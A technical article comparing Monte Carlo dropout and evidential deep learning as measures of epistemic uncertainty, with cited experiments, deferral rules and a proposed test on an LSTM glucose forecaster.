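An ideal signal does not have to fall with every new observation. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* that mutual information, an entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty, cannot rise on average as data accumulate, although a single surprising observation can raise it.

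The most direct comparison of the two signals comes from Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*. They fitted both methods to a curve that oscillates quickly on the left, where noise is low, and slowly on the right, where noise is high. For reference, they trained 200 ordinary networks, with ten random initialisations on each of 20 fresh datasets, and measured how much the forecasts varied. The table shows average epistemic variances.

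| Training points | Reference | Dropout | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.013 |

The reference fell by two thirds, the dropout signal barely changed, and the evidential signal quadrupled. The evidential network's noise estimate also tripled, from 0.21 to 0.67. Both parts of evidential uncertainty contain the factor $\beta/(\alpha-1)$, so whatever raised the noise estimate probably raised the epistemic part too. Overfitting is a likely cause, because after 5,000 epochs on 100 points, the training errors may have been so small that the network's estimates of both kinds of uncertainty were low.

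Sources disagree about whether dropout uncertainty in regression shrinks with more training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, finds that it looks the same at all training sizes in regression but shrinks in classification. Kendall and Gal found that it fell with more training images in both. For classification, the way networks compute probabilities may explain part of the fall. In a two-class network, a small change in the raw output changes the probability by $p(1-p)$ times as much, where $p$ is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. As more data make the predictions more confident, the same spread in raw outputs therefore produces a smaller spread in probabilities. A glucose forecast does not convert its outputs to probabilities, so the classification results are weak evidence about it.

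Fellaji and colleagues trained image classifiers on nested subsets of increasing size. On three datasets, each step to a larger subset lowered the dropout signal in 100%, 92% and 77% of comparisons and the evidential signal in 92%, 88% and 92%. These percentages show how often each signal fell but not by how much, so they are compatible with Shen and colleagues' finding that evidential uncertainty stays almost constant. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) also reports that on CIFAR-10 the dropout signal can rise and fall as training data grow.

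*Concrete Dropout* (2017) describes a method for learning the dropout rate during training. On data from a noisy straight line, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 with ten points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and epistemic uncertainty also fell.

Epistemic variance should rise with noise. If $n$ readings determine an average and each has noise variance $\sigma^2$, the epistemic variance of that average is $\sigma^2/n$, so quadrupling the noise variance should quadruple the epistemic variance. An evidential network would reproduce this if $\nu$ stayed at $n$. Its only fault is that noise also lowers $\nu$ during training, which raises the epistemic variance further. For dropout with a noise output, the loss divides the penalty on the spread by the predicted noise variance, so it restrains the spread less in noisy regions.

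Changing the seed can change both a network's uncertainty estimate and its forecast. The estimate varied across the five runs behind the last row of the table of conditions, though those runs may also have used different data. The variation in the forecast is a source of epistemic uncertainty. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) separated the effects of changing the seed and resampling the training data in four classification tasks, and found that resampling contributed only 11% to 66% as much as changing the seed. A single dropout or evidential network comes from one seed, so it cannot measure this variation directly.

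### Four combinations and the decision to defer

Whether a forecaster should defer to a person depends on what the deferral is supposed to achieve. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, worked out the best rule for several goals. To minimise the average loss on the forecasts it keeps, a program should defer those with the highest total uncertainty. To minimise avoidable loss, it should defer those with the highest epistemic uncertainty. If both must stay below set limits, the best score is a weighted sum,

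$$
(1-w)A + wE, \qquad \tfrac12 \le w \le 1,
$$

where $A$ is the true aleatoric part and $E$ is the true epistemic part. Suppose a forecast after a meal has $A = 400$ and $E = 20$, and one during exercise has $A = 100$ and $E = 150$. At $w = 0.5$, the meal forecast goes to the person first. Above about $w = 0.7$, the exercise forecast does.

The rule is less useful when its parts have to be estimated. Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 methods, including dropout and evidential networks, on images that several people had labelled. On the two datasets where the goals clearly conflicted, the best weighted sum was typically only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than the best single estimate.

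Whether a person can improve a forecast also depends on what they know. Someone who is about to eat a snack can improve a glucose forecast even when the network classifies all of its uncertainty as noise. A doctor looking at the same 36 readings may not be able to improve it, even when the epistemic signal is high.

The two signals have different scales, so each can reasonably be called "high" when it exceeds its own 95th percentile for familiar validation windows at the same forecast step.

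| Dropout | Evidential | Possible explanations | Reasonable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Familiar input, or a change that neither signal detects | Use total uncertainty and check the raw readings |
| High | High | Unfamiliar input, or strong noise that raises both | Defer, especially if the noise estimate is ordinary |
| High | Low | New combination of units, or large contributions that happen to cancel | Defer if errors are costly, and record the outcome |
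| Low | High | Noise, slow learning or an unlucky seed, but possibly an unfamiliar input | Compare other seeds, and defer if the signal stays high |

Deferring to a person whenever either signal is high can roughly double the number of forecasts that person must review, compared with using one signal. A glucose monitor makes 288 forecasts a day, and each signal alone would flag about 14 of them on a familiar day. If the flags were independent, deferring on either would send 28 forecasts to a person, while requiring both would send fewer than one. If both signals always flagged the same forecasts, either rule would send 14. The total variance should therefore set the basic deferral rule until held-out data show that one of the epistemic signals improves it.

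### Why neither agreement nor disagreement settles the matter

When the signals disagree, it is risky to trust whichever method seems more reliable in general. In the experiment by Jiménez and colleagues, dropout gave the higher uncertainty with 100 points and was closer to the reference. With 500 points, the evidential network gave the higher uncertainty and matched the reference exactly on average. That match was probably luck, because the network's noise estimate was much further from the truth than dropout's.

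Monte Carlo dropout can also come close to the reference variance by luck, because its estimate depends on the chosen dropout rate. On New York taxi trips, a rate of 0.2 gave an average epistemic variance of 0.0106, compared with a reference of 0.0129. With the same weights, a rate of 0.5 would have made the variance roughly four times as large.

The two uncertainty signals can agree because they share a fault. Two LSTMs trained to make the same forecasts may both discard the same information, such as signs that a heart-rate sensor is broken, before it reaches the output layer. If the dropout and evidential outputs share one LSTM, neither receives the information it discards.

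Both networks can also make the same systematic error. In the curve experiment with 500 points, the average error in the mean forecast was 0.12 for dropout and 0.17 for the evidential network, but their epistemic standard deviations were only about 0.09 and 0.11. Jiménez and colleagues found that such bias was largely unrelated to the epistemic estimates, and they recommend treating those estimates as lower bounds.

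Some of the error that the epistemic signals miss appears in the noise estimate. If the true noise variance is 100 and the forecast is always 10 units too low, a noise output learns a variance of $100 + 10^2 = 200$, while the dropout spread may not change. This is another reason to base deferral on total uncertainty, even when both epistemic signals are low.

### A test on one recurrent forecaster

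A reader with a reasonably large dataset could measure the agreement directly. For glucose, the experiment might run as follows:

1. **Match the networks.** Use the same LSTM, window, optimiser and mask placement throughout. Give the dropout network a t distribution for the noise, with outputs for the centre, scale and degrees of freedom. The evidential network already has a t likelihood, so the noise models then match. Add a third network with the t distribution but no dropout as a control.
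2. **Withhold one regime.** Remove all windows that include hard exercise from training and tuning. Keep later ordinary days as the familiar test set, with a gap between training and test periods so that windows do not overlap. Repeat the experiment with other regimes withheld.
3. **Grow the training set.** Train on 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the remaining days, with each subset containing the previous one. Keep the number of gradient steps fixed, since $\nu$ can fall with every step. Fix the dropout rate and $\lambda$ first, then repeat with both tuned at each size.
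4. **Use ten seeds.** The main dropout and evidential runs at fixed settings then require 100 trained networks. Use at least 100 dropout passes per forecast.
5. **Correlate the signals.** Compute Spearman's correlation between the two epistemic variances separately for each forecast step, and separately for familiar and withheld windows.
6. **Test the gap.** Check whether the difference between the signals predicts errors that total uncertainty does not.

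The networks should start from random weights. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that uncertainty stayed completely flat when a pretrained language model was fine-tuned on increasingly large subsets, because the extra data were tiny compared with the pretraining data. Network size should also stay fixed. Fellaji and colleagues found that larger networks did not raise either signal in at least 84% of comparisons, although uncertainty should increase with the number of parameters.

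Rank correlation is the right measure for comparing the two signals because their scales differ. Jain and Bates compared dropout with an estimate based on influence functions, which approximate how each training example affects a prediction. The two were correlated, but the influence-function estimates were a tenth as large.

The correlation between the two signals needs to be compared with two others. The first is the correlation between seeds of the same method. If dropout seeds correlate at 0.8 and evidential seeds at 0.5, the two methods can be expected to correlate at no more than about $\sqrt{0.8\times0.5} = 0.63$, even if they measure the same thing. The second is the correlation that noise alone would produce. If each signal correlates at 0.7 with the noise estimate and they have nothing else in common, they will still correlate at about 0.49. A partial rank correlation that removes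 the effect of the noise estimate would measure the remaining agreement.

For the last step, convert each signal to its percentile among familiar validation windows, written as a number from 0 to 1. Call these $r_D$ for dropout and $r_E$ for evidential. Then fit

$$
\log E\bigl[(y-\hat y)^2\bigr] = a + b\log V + c\,(r_D-r_E),
$$

where $V$ is the total variance of the network whose errors are being tested. Gamma regression, a standard method for positive outcomes, can fit this equation to one set of days, and later days can test it. If $c$ is near zero, the gap adds nothing to total uncertainty. If $c = 0.5$, a window with $r_D = 0.9$ and $r_E = 0.1$ has an expected squared error about 1.5 times as large as one with equal percentiles and the same $V$. A negative $c$ would favour the evidential signal. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole patients, because windows overlap.

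Two small classifiers can locate a fault shared by both signals. One learns to separate the withheld windows from familiar ones using the raw readings, and the other using only the final hidden state. If the first has an AUROC of 0.95 and the second 0.55, the LSTM has lost the information that both signals depend on. If both classifiers separate the windows but the epistemic signals do not, the problem is in the output layer or the loss.

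### Methods that combine the two

Several methods join dropout with evidential learning. Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, convert the dropout passes of an ordinary classifier into an evidential uncertainty. If the predicted class has average probability $m$ and variance $v$ across the passes, matching these to a Dirichlet distribution gives

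$$
S = \frac{m(1-m)}{v} - 1, \qquad u = \frac{K}{|S|},
$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. With three classes, $m = 0.7$ and $v = 0.02$, $S$ is 9.5 and $u$ is 0.32. If $v$ rises to 0.1, $u$ rises to 2.7. In an ordinary evidential classifier $u$ cannot exceed 1, so the two scales are not comparable.

They tested the method on Titanic passenger records and handwritten digits, using 100 passes. The unseen inputs for the Titanic classifier were records of forest fires. The table gives median uncertainties.

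| Method | Titanic test data | With added noise | Forest fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential classifier | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.003 |
| Second evidential classifier, with a different loss | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.012 |
| Dirichlet-based dropout | 0.026 | 0.028 | 2.0 |

Both evidential classifiers became almost certain about the forest fires, possibly because their evidence can grow with the size of the inputs. The combined method's uncertainty rose sharply on the fires but hardly changed when noise cut its accuracy from 78% to 63%. In the digit experiment, its uncertainty was 0.33 for test images, 0.53 for noisy digits and 19.19 for pictures of clothing. The increase for noisy digits was also small, given that accuracy on them was only 10%.

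The forest-fire result needs checking. With two classes, a median of 2.0 means $S$ is either 1 or −1. If every pass gives the predicted class a probability of exactly 1, then $m(1-m)$ and $v$ are both zero. A program that adds a tiny constant to $v$ to avoid dividing by zero would then get $S = -1$, and taking the absolute value would make complete agreement between passes count as high uncertainty. This cannot explain the clothing result, which corresponds to $|S| = 0.52$.

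The method also uses no evidential training, so it only rescales the information from dropout. A forecaster could do the same by dividing the noise variance by the dropout variance and using the result as $\nu$, the number of imagined observations. With a noise variance of 100 and a dropout variance of 22.8, $\nu$ is about 4.4.

Shen and colleagues' remedy trains an evidential network to reproduce the spread of predictions from other models or from dropout passes. As a group, the versions of this remedy detected unseen images and wrong predictions better than classical evidential classifiers, especially on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The versions based on ensembles and on random subsets of the data did best, which suggests that the source of the spread matters more than the evidential form of the output.

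For a recurrent forecaster, the simplest combination may be to keep the evidential layer's t distribution but ignore its split between noise and epistemic uncertainty. The whole variance of the t distribution then counts as noise, and the epistemic part comes from the dropout masks. This keeps the heavy tails and avoids relying on $\nu$, though it still counts some dropout variance twice. The proposed test already uses this combination as its dropout network, so it would show whether the evidential split adds anything.
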